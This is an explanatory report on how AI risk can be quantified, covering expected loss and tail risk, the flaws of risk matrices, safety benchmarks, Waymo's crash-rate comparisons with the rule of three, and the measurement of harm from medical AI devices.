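# Measuring AI risk in numbers: why domain-specific methods are scarce and what a usable metric needs

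## What it means to put a number on AI risk, and how few methods do

Measuring AI risk means estimating how much harm an AI system is likely to do, and how often, in figures that other people can check and compare. Demand for such figures has grown as AI has spread. Banks use AI to score loan applicants, hospitals use it to read scans, and taxi companies use it to drive cars. Each of these is a domain, meaning a field of use with its own tasks, harms, rules and records. Boards, insurers and regulators want to know how risky the systems are, and some laws, including the European Union's AI Act of 2024, require companies to find out. Many assessments express the risk as a word such as "high" or a colour on a chart. Quantitative methods, which produce a probability, a rate or an amount of harm, are scarce for AI in any particular domain.

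### Hazard, harm and risk

The vocabulary of risk is older than AI, and much of it comes from nuclear engineering. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) distinguishes hazard from risk, two words that people mix up in everyday speech. A hazard is a source of danger, while risk also includes how likely that source is to do damage. The ocean is a hazard, but crossing it is far riskier in a rowboat than on a liner. Similarly, a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that invents court cases is a hazard to a law firm. If a lawyer files an invented case, the harm might be a fine or a lost client. Having a clerk look up every citation reduces the risk without removing the hazard.

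Kaplan and Garrick broke risk analysis into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it happens. Each scenario *s* forms a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*) with its likelihood *p* and a measure of the damage *x*. They define risk as the whole list of triplets. Analysts usually call *x* the severity. To add up harm over a period, they also need the exposure, the number of occasions on which harm could occur, such as miles driven, patients seen or conversations held.

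Nobody can list every scenario. Critics had made this objection to the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 American report that put probabilities on nuclear accidents. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and proposed adding a final category, "other", with its own probability. The analyst estimates that probability from whatever evidence there is, including the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet.

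They also distinguished frequency from probability. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, like a crash rate. A probability, in their usage, is a degree of confidence, which an analyst can hold even about an event that has never occurred. Companies can count the crashes of driverless cars, but if no biological attack planned with a chatbot has taken place, any figure for the risk of one expresses somebody's confidence, however carefully reached.

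### Expected loss, and what an average hides

The simplest way to turn the list into one number is to calculate the expected loss, the average harm over a period:

expected loss = number of uses × probability of a harmful event per use × harm per event

Suppose a bank's chatbot answers 2 million questions a year, one answer in 100,000 leads to a costly mistake, and each mistake costs €500 on average. The bank should expect 20 mistakes and a loss of €10,000 a year. Engineers also usually measure risk in euros per year, according to *Definition of Risk*, a page of TU Delft's online textbook. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical method for tracking an AI system's risk over time, similarly defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from the system's behaviour. Before its ratings can guide a decision, somebody has to specify what counts as harm in the domain and how much of it is acceptable.

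Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that even the probability depends on which event the assessor picks, so the same system can look safe or dangerous. The chance that any given answer from the bank's chatbot does harm is 0.001%, but the chance that at least one answer does harm during the year is above 99.99%. Both figures are correct, and a company that wants a low rating will quote the figure per answer. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". They also describe a cruder form, in which a company collects little data, observes no harm and therefore reports a risk of zero.

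Severity is hard to express in a single unit. Money works for a lost payment but is a poor measure of harm to privacy or free expression, though courts do sometimes put a price on such harms. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent outside the EU. Where a price makes no sense, they suggest ranking harms by how seriously they interfere with a right. But a ranking doesn't show how much worse one harm is than another, so nobody can multiply it by a probability to get an expected loss.

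The larger problem is that expected loss is an average, so it can conceal tail risk, the risk of rare events that are far more harmful than the usual ones. If the bank also runs an automated trading system that does no damage in a normal year but has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a failure that costs €10 million, that system's expected loss is €10,000 a year, the same as the chatbot's. The chatbot's losses would fall between €5,000 and €15,000 in nearly every year, provided that its mistakes occur independently and each cost about the same, but a single failure of the trading system could bankrupt a small lender.

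For this reason Kaplan and Garrick disliked the formula "probability times consequence". They preferred a curve that shows, for every level of damage, the chance of exceeding it. At €1 million, the chatbot's curve is practically zero, while the trading system's is 1 in 1,000. Gasiola and colleagues find a similar concern in the AI Act, which bans some practices because their effects are severe, regardless of how likely those effects are. A regulator who looked only at expected loss would allow some of those practices.

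### Words, scores and colours

Many assessors do not calculate even an average, and instead give their result in words. Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst writing for the Hoover Institution in 2025, says such qualitative assessments typically produce an adjective, such as "small", or a comparison with some other risk, whereas quantitative ones compute the probabilities and consequences of failure scenarios.

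Semi-quantitative methods fall between qualitative and quantitative ones. The assessor turns judgements into points and combines them into a score. Canada's federal government has required an assessment of this kind since 2019 for projects that automate decisions about people. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) reports that the form has 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, and that the answers place a system on one of four levels. Level I requires basic paperwork, while Level IV, for uses such as parole decisions, requires external peer review and a way for a person to override the system. The levels sort projects well enough for administrative use, but nobody can convert them into wrongful decisions per year.

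A popular tool of this kind is the risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side, bands of severity along the other and a colour in each cell. Suppose that a bank's matrix counts a chance below 10% a year as "unlikely" and a chance of 10% to 50% as "possible", and that any loss between €100,000 and €1 million is "moderate". Unlikely and moderate makes green; possible and moderate makes amber. Here are three invented risks, each of which can strike at most once a year:

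| Risk | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Colour | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | €900,000 | Green | €81,000 |
| B | 12% | €120,000 | Amber | €14,400 |
| C | 45% | €950,000 | Amber | €427,500 |

A manager who follows the colours will deal with B before A, although A's expected loss is more than five times B's. They will also treat B and C alike, although C's expected loss is about thirty times B's.

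*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that such faults are general. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They do worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, as with A and B, where the likelier risk is the milder one. Cox showed that people who follow the matrix in such cases can do worse than people who choose at random. The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that many real situations fit this pattern, with frequent small risks and rare large ones.

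Cox advised using risk matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements inside them. Enríquez (2025) is more critical in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, complaining that untrained risk managers are imposing heat maps and checklists on a field whose engineers already measure uncertainty with statistics.

The best argument for putting numbers on AI risk is that a numerical forecast can be shown to be wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives the example of a forecast that damages will rise tenfold. If yearly estimates of harm show no change, reviewers know where to start looking for the error. A forecast that damages will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This check only works where somebody keeps yearly estimates.

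### Why a benchmark score is not a risk estimate

AI developers already publish many numbers, and a large share of them are benchmark scores. A capability benchmark measures what an AI model can do on a fixed set of test tasks, such as what share of a set of mathematics problems it solves. A capability score describes the hazard, though it is easy to see why people might read it as the risk, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists benchmarks among the methods of risk analysis. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that capabilities are sources of risk and should not be treated as the risk itself. For example, a model that can find software flaws does damage only if somebody uses it against a target and the target's defences fail.

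Safety benchmarks come closer to measuring risk because they test whether a model behaves harmfully. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. In 166, the main or only result is a pass/fail rate. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Most of these benchmarks therefore give a rough proxy for *p* under test conditions and no measure of *x*.

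Converting a pass/fail rate into a financial loss requires several other figures. Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright infringement might cost a medium-sized platform that runs GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The model failed 0.6% of the copyright tests on a benchmark called HarmBench. They multiply this rate by the share of real queries that try to get round a model's safeguards (about 1%), the share of infringements that end in litigation (about 0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591. The product is roughly $14,000 a year, which they report as an order of magnitude, $10,000.

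Of the five factors, only the 0.6% comes from the benchmark. The rest come from chat logs, legal data and usage estimates, and some are uncertain. For instance, the 1% covers attempts to get round the safeguards for any purpose, but Yu and colleagues use it for copyright attempts alone, so it is probably too high. More severe damages or a very large platform would raise the result by a factor of 100 to 1,000. They present the calculation as an illustration, and it is a good one because anyone pricing this risk would need to get those other four numbers from somewhere.

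Differences in exposure alone can dominate a risk comparison. Yu and colleagues also tested how chatbots reply to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the "good" standard 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, largely because the calculation gives OpenAI's platform a 59% share of use and Anthropic's 3%. The burden is an index for setting priorities, not a count of injured teenagers, and several of its inputs are assumptions.

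A score may also have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things they could not observe directly, such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two classic checks to AI. Tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), so a model that does well on one set of mathematics problems should do well on another. The agreement should also be specific to that ability (discriminant validity). If mathematics scores track translation scores as closely as they track each other, they may reflect something more general than mathematics.

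Many benchmarks come without evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of this construct validity and that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. The paper uses AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator, to show how a respectable test can mislead. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

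The gap is even wider for risk, because the harm happens outside the test. If a model's toxicity score, which rates how offensive its output is, falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users do not necessarily suffer half the harm. Yu and colleagues observe that researchers have seldom checked such scales against real outcomes.

### What the reviews of the field have found

Early reviews of AI risk assessment methods found questionnaires. For *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) searched academic databases and Google in November 2022 for ways to assess AI risk. Their search terms combined "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with "risk" or "impact" and with verbs such as assess, measure, mitigate and manage. They then set the academic papers aside to study what organisations were using in practice, which left 16 frameworks from governments,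 companies and non-profit groups.

Five of the 16 were designed for a specific use. Three addressed the public sector, one AI that affects children, and one projects seeking access to a planned British collection of medical images. None was specific to banking, insurance or driving. Three of the 16 offered only general guidance. The other 13 laid out a procedure, always based on a questionnaire or checklist. The more developed tools, such as the EU's and Canada's, calculated scores automatically, but from answers that the project's own staff might supply. Xia and colleagues warned of biased results and called for more objective techniques.

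That study is now dated, since its search took place in the month ChatGPT was released. It also excluded academic papers, where a new quantitative method would probably have appeared first, and Xia and colleagues did not count quantitative methods. Their paper is therefore good evidence of which ready-made methods were available to companies in 2022, but weaker evidence of what researchers had developed.

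The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to the document, current approaches to AI risk assessment generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Benchmarks and audits often have weak construct validity, and their results may not carry over to real use. Quantitative risk assessment usually borrows methods from insurance, which handle monetary damage well but can miss harms that arise when several risks interact. The document lists quantitative methods designed for AI as an open area of research. The breadth of the group gives these findings weight, but the document covers mainly general-purpose AI and sets research priorities rather than surveying what individual industries do.

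Newer reviews do not suggest that the gap has closed. In a July 2026 overview, Irigoyen and colleagues write that current approaches often remain theoretical or domain-specific and lack thorough testing across organisations. They treat domain-specificity as a shortcoming because they want a framework that applies everywhere, though a hospital or a bank might well consider it a strength. They give few domain examples, chiefly a set of risk indicators for finance and some work on AI explanations for schoolchildren. They do not count the methods that yield a probability or an amount of harm, so the claim that such methods are scarce rests on the judgement of people who know the literature.

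*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (September 2026) finds that most frameworks still focus on checklists and controls inside the company that provides the AI. It argues that such data can help estimate likelihood, but that estimating severity requires evidence of what happened to people outside the company. Enríquez reports that guidance useful for implementation is rare and that the most important task is fitting the metrics to specific scenarios, though the paper's own examples include toy tables of five and twenty people.

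*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the documents in which AI developers explain how they will handle severe risks. One criterion requires a limit on acceptable risk stated entirely in numbers, as severity times probability, and one developer's framework scored 0% on it. The framework scored 10% on an easier criterion, which accepts descriptions of scenarios with probabilities attached, and only because it mentioned an intention to quantify.

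Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, gives the fullest account of what is missing. They study risk models, which are explicit chains from a source of danger to a harm, with a probability or quantity at each step. They sort the evidence for those steps into three kinds. Experimental evidence comes from benchmarks and simulations, and shows that a capability exists but not how often anyone will use it or with what result. Historical evidence comes from incident records, which are skewed by selective reporting and often omit AI's role. Expert evidence comes from elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates from people who know the field. Elicitation takes time and money, and experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no test results or incidents to calibrate on.

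Most current models combine their parameters as if they were independent. But a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and with AI many of them probably are. For example, a system that is good at writing malicious software is likely to be good at hiding it too.

An actuary can check a flood model against flood records. The catastrophes that concern Jackson and colleagues have not happened, and records of near misses are poor, so a modeller has no outcomes to validate against, and waiting for some would defeat the purpose of the model. The workshop proposed partial substitutes, such as varying one input to see how much the result changes, but such a test can show only that a model is stable, not that it is right. The discussion also suggested that many present methods give only a lower bound, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. That would mean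 they leave out the scenarios that Kaplan and Garrick group under "other".

This paper is of limited use to ordinary industries. It covers catastrophic misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. It leaves out algorithmic bias and job losses, and it proposes no complete model for any domain. Outcome data is also less scarce in fields such as driving and medicine, where crashes and harm to patients happen often enough to be counted.

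## Driverless cars: counting crashes per mile

Driverless taxis are one of the few uses of AI where people can count the harm directly, because a crash has a time and a place and the operator knows how far its cars have driven. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its number of crashes of a given severity per million miles beside an estimate for human drivers in the same cities.

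### How the rate works

The numerator comes from crash reports. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, regardless of fault, under a rule called the Standing General Order. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one report from June 2026. A speeding SUV in Scottsdale, Arizona, ran into a Waymo car that was waiting at a red light, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo's injury rate includes crashes like this one.

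The denominator is the number of miles Waymo's cars have driven with no human at the wheel, whether or not they carried a passenger.

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and official traffic estimates in the counties where it operates, counting each crashed vehicle rather than each crash. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A company's record should be compared with the second rate. In 2022, per million miles driven, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the first figure by mistake would make a driverless fleet look more than 70% worse than it is.

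Waymo then adjusts the human crash rate by leaving out freeways, because its own figures cover only surface streets, and by giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Crash rates vary considerably by district. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, describes a driverless service in San Francisco that began in relatively safe areas. After its commercial launch, the service moved into denser areas, where the expected human crash rate was over 30% above the county average.

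The last adjustment is for crashes not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers by almost half. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse by comparison. It also cannot adjust for the time of day, because the official traffic data are annual averages.

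### Waymo's figures to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
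| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals are based on the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply (3, about 183 and 80). They are a little too narrow because they treat the human rates as exact. Those rates are uncertain, partly because the 32% correction is a national estimate and Waymo says that reporting habits may differ between cities.

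The largest reduction, 95%, is based on the fewest crashes. Average human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths over the same distance, and Waymo had 3. Waymo includes a crash in this category only if the police report confirms how bad the injury was, and it marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. A few late reports could lower the 95% figure by several percentage points, but Waymo's count would still be far below the human average.

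The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. For front-to-rear crashes the figures were 88 and 169, and this type made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo reported that injury crashes were 92% lower for pedestrians, 82% lower for cyclists and 82% lower for motorcyclists. By June 2026, the mileage had grown almost fivefold and the reductions were 93%, 86% and 82%.

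### A check by outside researchers

All of this comes from the company whose cars are being tested. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, released its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is based on the federal crash reports, which cover every operator. The researchers merged duplicates and removed incidents that were not really crashes, such as a car running over small debris, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police.

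Only 159 passed, including the doubtful cases, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Those 64 crashes in 50 million miles give a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The study's obvious weakness is that the researchers decided which crashes counted as reportable. Their judgements fit the evidence, since the police had been involved in 68% of the crashes they called reportable and 16% of those they rejected. The study is also not fully independent, because the mileage figures come from Waymo and two of the three researchers had earlier written a checklist of good practice with Waymo staff. Still, it reaches a similar result using a different method, without correcting for unreported human crashes.

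The two analyses differ more about human drivers than the similar headline figures suggest. These are their human rates for injury crashes, per million miles:

| Area | Waymo's human rate | The same without the correction for unreported crashes | IIHS's human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The correction explains nearly all of the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but not in San Francisco. The most likely reason is that IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's rate gives most weight to the dense districts where its cars operate. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco by the company's method and 76% fewer by IIHS's. For all police-reportable crashes, IIHS found a reduction of only 35%. Waymo's method is probably fairer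 for judging the driving because it compares the cars with people driving in similar places, but it needs more data and modelling.

### Objections to the comparison

Many driverless cars are empty, so they have no occupants to injure in a crash. Nobody was inside the car in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that IIHS counted. Jang (2026) measured the effect across all driverless operators in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. Someone was hurt in 66% of the crashes with human drivers in the comparison and 28% of the driverless ones. The share was 44% among driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

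Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car, and that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes that set off an airbag are down by 82%, the same as injury crashes. IIHS's data support the reply, since Waymo also had 63% fewer crashes without injuries, which empty seats cannot explain. Waymo's cars do crash less, but the 82% reduction in injury crashes is not a reliable measure of a passenger's risk on a ride, because it includes trips with no one on board.

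Other critics, including Streetsblog USA (2026) when the IIHS study came out, think the average human driver is too low a bar because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo answers that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. The nearest substitute is a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models. Drivers of recent models are a somewhat higher bar, but they also include drunk drivers.

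The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects that Waymo has driven too little, only about 0.004% of the distance Americans drive in a year (thevergetoday.pages.dev, 2026). Waymo's reply is correct for injuries. The precision of the comparison depends on how many crashes the smaller fleet has had, and 183 injury crashes are plenty for that purpose, however far everybody else drives. The objection is much stronger for deaths, which Waymo says it has too few miles to report separately.

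### The rule of three, and what can be concluded about deaths

A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose every mile carries the same small chance *p* of a fatal crash, independently of the others. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

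Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is tiny, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *p* ≈ 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After a million miles without a death, the true rate could still be as high as three per million miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, used the exact version of this formula to calculate how much test driving would be enough. Americans then suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the test cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles.

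Their other tests require more driving. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. A test with an 80% chance of showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by driving them before release.

Waymo has now driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the distance in the first test, and it added about 100 million of them in the first half of 2026. Kalra and Paddock were still right, because Waymo drove most of those miles after opening its taxi service to the public.

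The distance needed also depends on the human rate used for comparison. Scanlon and colleagues give 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, which would reduce the requirement to 250 million miles. According to the website Driverless Future, RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. IIHS counted crashes and found that human drivers in Waymo's areas were in 4,895 fatal ones over 222 billion miles. That rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles when each vehicle involved is counted, reduces the requirement to about 136 million miles.

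At that rate, average human drivers would have been in only one fatal crash over the 50 million miles that IIHS studied. Waymo was in none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have been in none about a third of the time.

Over 271.3 million miles the expected number for human drivers rises to six. Waymo doesn't say how many of its three crashes with serious injuries or deaths were fatal. The rule of three extends to records that are not clean, with a larger number in place of the 3:

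| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Highest rate compatible with the record, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

If Waymo's cars had zero or one fatal crash, their rate would be below the human rate of 2.2 at 95% confidence, but two or three would leave it unclear whether their rate is lower. The estimate is rough because the human rate comes from earlier years and somewhat different areas. Since serious crashes are so much rarer for Waymo's cars, it is reasonable to believe that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but the published death count does not yet prove it.

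A single event can change the answer, and deciding whether to count it may be awkward. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports, from the police account, that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. A count that ignores fault would include this crash, but the table is unaffected because Dallas is not among the five areas in Waymo's figures and the crash came after June.

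### Why the method works for Waymo and hardly anyone else

The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and Scanlon and colleagues know of no other operator that has released enough data for the same analysis. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023, and 10 involving Zoox, another robotaxi company. Without mileage data, people outside those two companies can't tell whether these counts are high or low.

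Jang compared the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. But the mix cannot show whether a fleet crashes more or less often overall.

Even counting the crashes takes a lot of work. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, mainly because operators send a truck for any car that cannot resume driving itself, so towing is a misleading sign of a severe crash. The companies also write the crash descriptions. When Jang had a language model read them, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. Teoh and colleagues reviewed their crash descriptions manually, an approach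 they call unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data collection system cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

A limited operating area also helps, because Waymo's cars keep to known streets in a few cities and an analyst can find comparable human drivers. The result then applies only to those streets, and IIHS warns that its findings may not hold in new cities. A new city also provides little data at first. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% above the human rate, based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles.

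Software updates cause the same problem, since each one changes the driver. Waymo pools all its miles, old and new, because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each part. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that a new version has fewer of them than human drivers, who have 0.21 per million miles. In March 2026 Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week, so that would take about three and a half weeks if every car ran the new version. For fatal crashes it would take eight months, and there would probably be another update by then.

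### Numerical targets in safety standards

Crash rates come too late to decide whether a car may go on the road. Aviation engineers work to a numerical limit. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) cite a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one failure in a billion hours. They want something similar for driverless cars and mention a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per head of population, which half the respondents in a survey would accept. But a rate per head is hard to apply to a vehicle because it depends on how much people travel.

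Standards for automated driving mostly require an argument that the vehicle is safe enough. UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence, but sets no required crash rate. The international standard ISO 26262 sets numerical limits on random hardware failures but not on bad driving decisions. Waymo approves its own releases using a safety case whose goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", and says its crash statistics are not meant to determine what is safe enough.

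The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but allow manufacturers to justify a different measure. By the rule of three, a company would need 30 million hours without a death to show from driving data alone that it meets this limit. At RAND's figure of 25 miles an hour, that is 750 million miles.

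## Medical AI: measuring harm to patients

Harm to patients is harder to count than car crashes. If a program misses a tumour on a scan, months may pass before a doctor finds it, and by then people may not connect the delay with the program. But medicine has long graded harm by severity, and researchers have begun to apply those grades to AI.

### How device makers define risk

Makers of medical devices, including medical software, commonly follow the international standard ISO 14971. The current edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), defines risk as the probability that harm occurs combined with its severity. Probability and severity are Kaplan and Garrick's *p* and *x*.

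ISO also separates a hazard from a "hazardous situation", in which people are exposed to the hazard. For a program that reads scans, the hazard might be a tendency to overlook small tumours. The hazardous situation begins when a doctor relies on the program for a patient who has a small tumour, and the harm is the damage the tumour does while it goes untreated. Manufacturers have to estimate the probability of that damage, not just how often the program makes a mistake.

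Makers must also set objective criteria for how much risk is acceptable. The standard does not set an acceptable level, so two makers of similar programs can accept different levels of risk. Companion guidance from ISO (2020) includes a clause on risks whose probability nobody can estimate.

### Why sensitivity and specificity do not give the risk

Tests of a diagnostic program usually yield two figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the program clears. Neither shows how many patients the program will fail, because that also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

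missed cases = number of patients × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity)

Suppose a program has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and two hospitals each use it on 10,000 people. One hospital screens people without symptoms, of whom 0.5% have cancer. The other tests people with suspicious symptoms, of whom 10% have cancer.

| | Screening | Symptom clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People with cancer | 50 | 1,000 |
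| Missed cancers | 5 | 100 |
| False alarms | 995 | 900 |
| Chance that a flagged person has cancer | 4.3% | 50% |
| Chance that a cleared person has cancer | 1 in 1,792 | 1 in 82 |

The program misses 20 times as many cancers in the clinic, although its error rates are the same. The number of false alarms hardly changes, so a hospital that tracked only false alarms would not notice the increase in missed cancers.

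A cancer that the program misses may not harm the patient, since a radiologist may read the scan too. If the radiologist catches 80% of the cancers that the program misses, the clinic's 100 missed cancers fall to 20. If both tend to overlook the same faint tumours, or if the radiologist trusts the program and looks less carefully, most of the 100 will still be missed. An estimate of risk in ISO's sense would need the number of cancers missed by both, along with evidence of how much a delayed diagnosis worsens a patient's chances.

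### What the public record discloses about cleared devices

To do this calculation, a hospital has to start with the manufacturer's test results, which are often missing from the public record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for each device it authorises. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but does not always require a clinical study.

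Several teams have reviewed the summaries. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covered 691 devices. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered 903. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covered all 168 devices authorised in 2024, the most recent full year. The percentages below are shares of all the devices in each review.

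| | 691 devices, 1995 to July 2023 | 903 devices, up to August 2024 | 168 devices, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity given | 24.0% | 20.3% | 32.1% |
| Specificity given | 22.0% | 19.5% | 29.2% |
| Information on patient groups | 4.5% gave demographic details | 16.1% gave data by sex, 13.0% by age | 43.5% gave patients' sex, 15.5% race or ethnicity |

Some of these devices, such as software that sharpens images, do not diagnose anything, so the first two rows somewhat overstate the gap. But some summaries omit even basic facts about the studies. In the 903-device review, 55.9% of summaries reported a clinical performance study, 24.1% stated that there had been none, and the rest did not specify. Only 12 devices had a randomised trial.

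Lin and colleagues found no sample size for 53.3% of devices. Their abstract describes this as the size of the training data, but their results seem to describe the studies used to assess the device, so the figure is a poor guide to how much makers disclose about training. Where summaries gave a sample size, the median was 300, which is too small to estimate sensitivity precisely. If 30 of 300 patients have cancer and the program finds 27 of them, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 73% to 98%. In the symptom clinic above, that interval corresponds to about 20 to 265 missed cancers.

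A single figure can also hide differences between groups of patients. Almarie and colleagues cite a review of AI for heart disease in which the gap in sensitivity between Black and White patients was as wide as 52.6% versus 39.6%. At those rates, the program would miss 474 of every 1,000 people with the disease in one group and 604 in the other. A hospital can't calculate this for a device whose summary leaves out race, as 84.5% of summaries from 2024 did.

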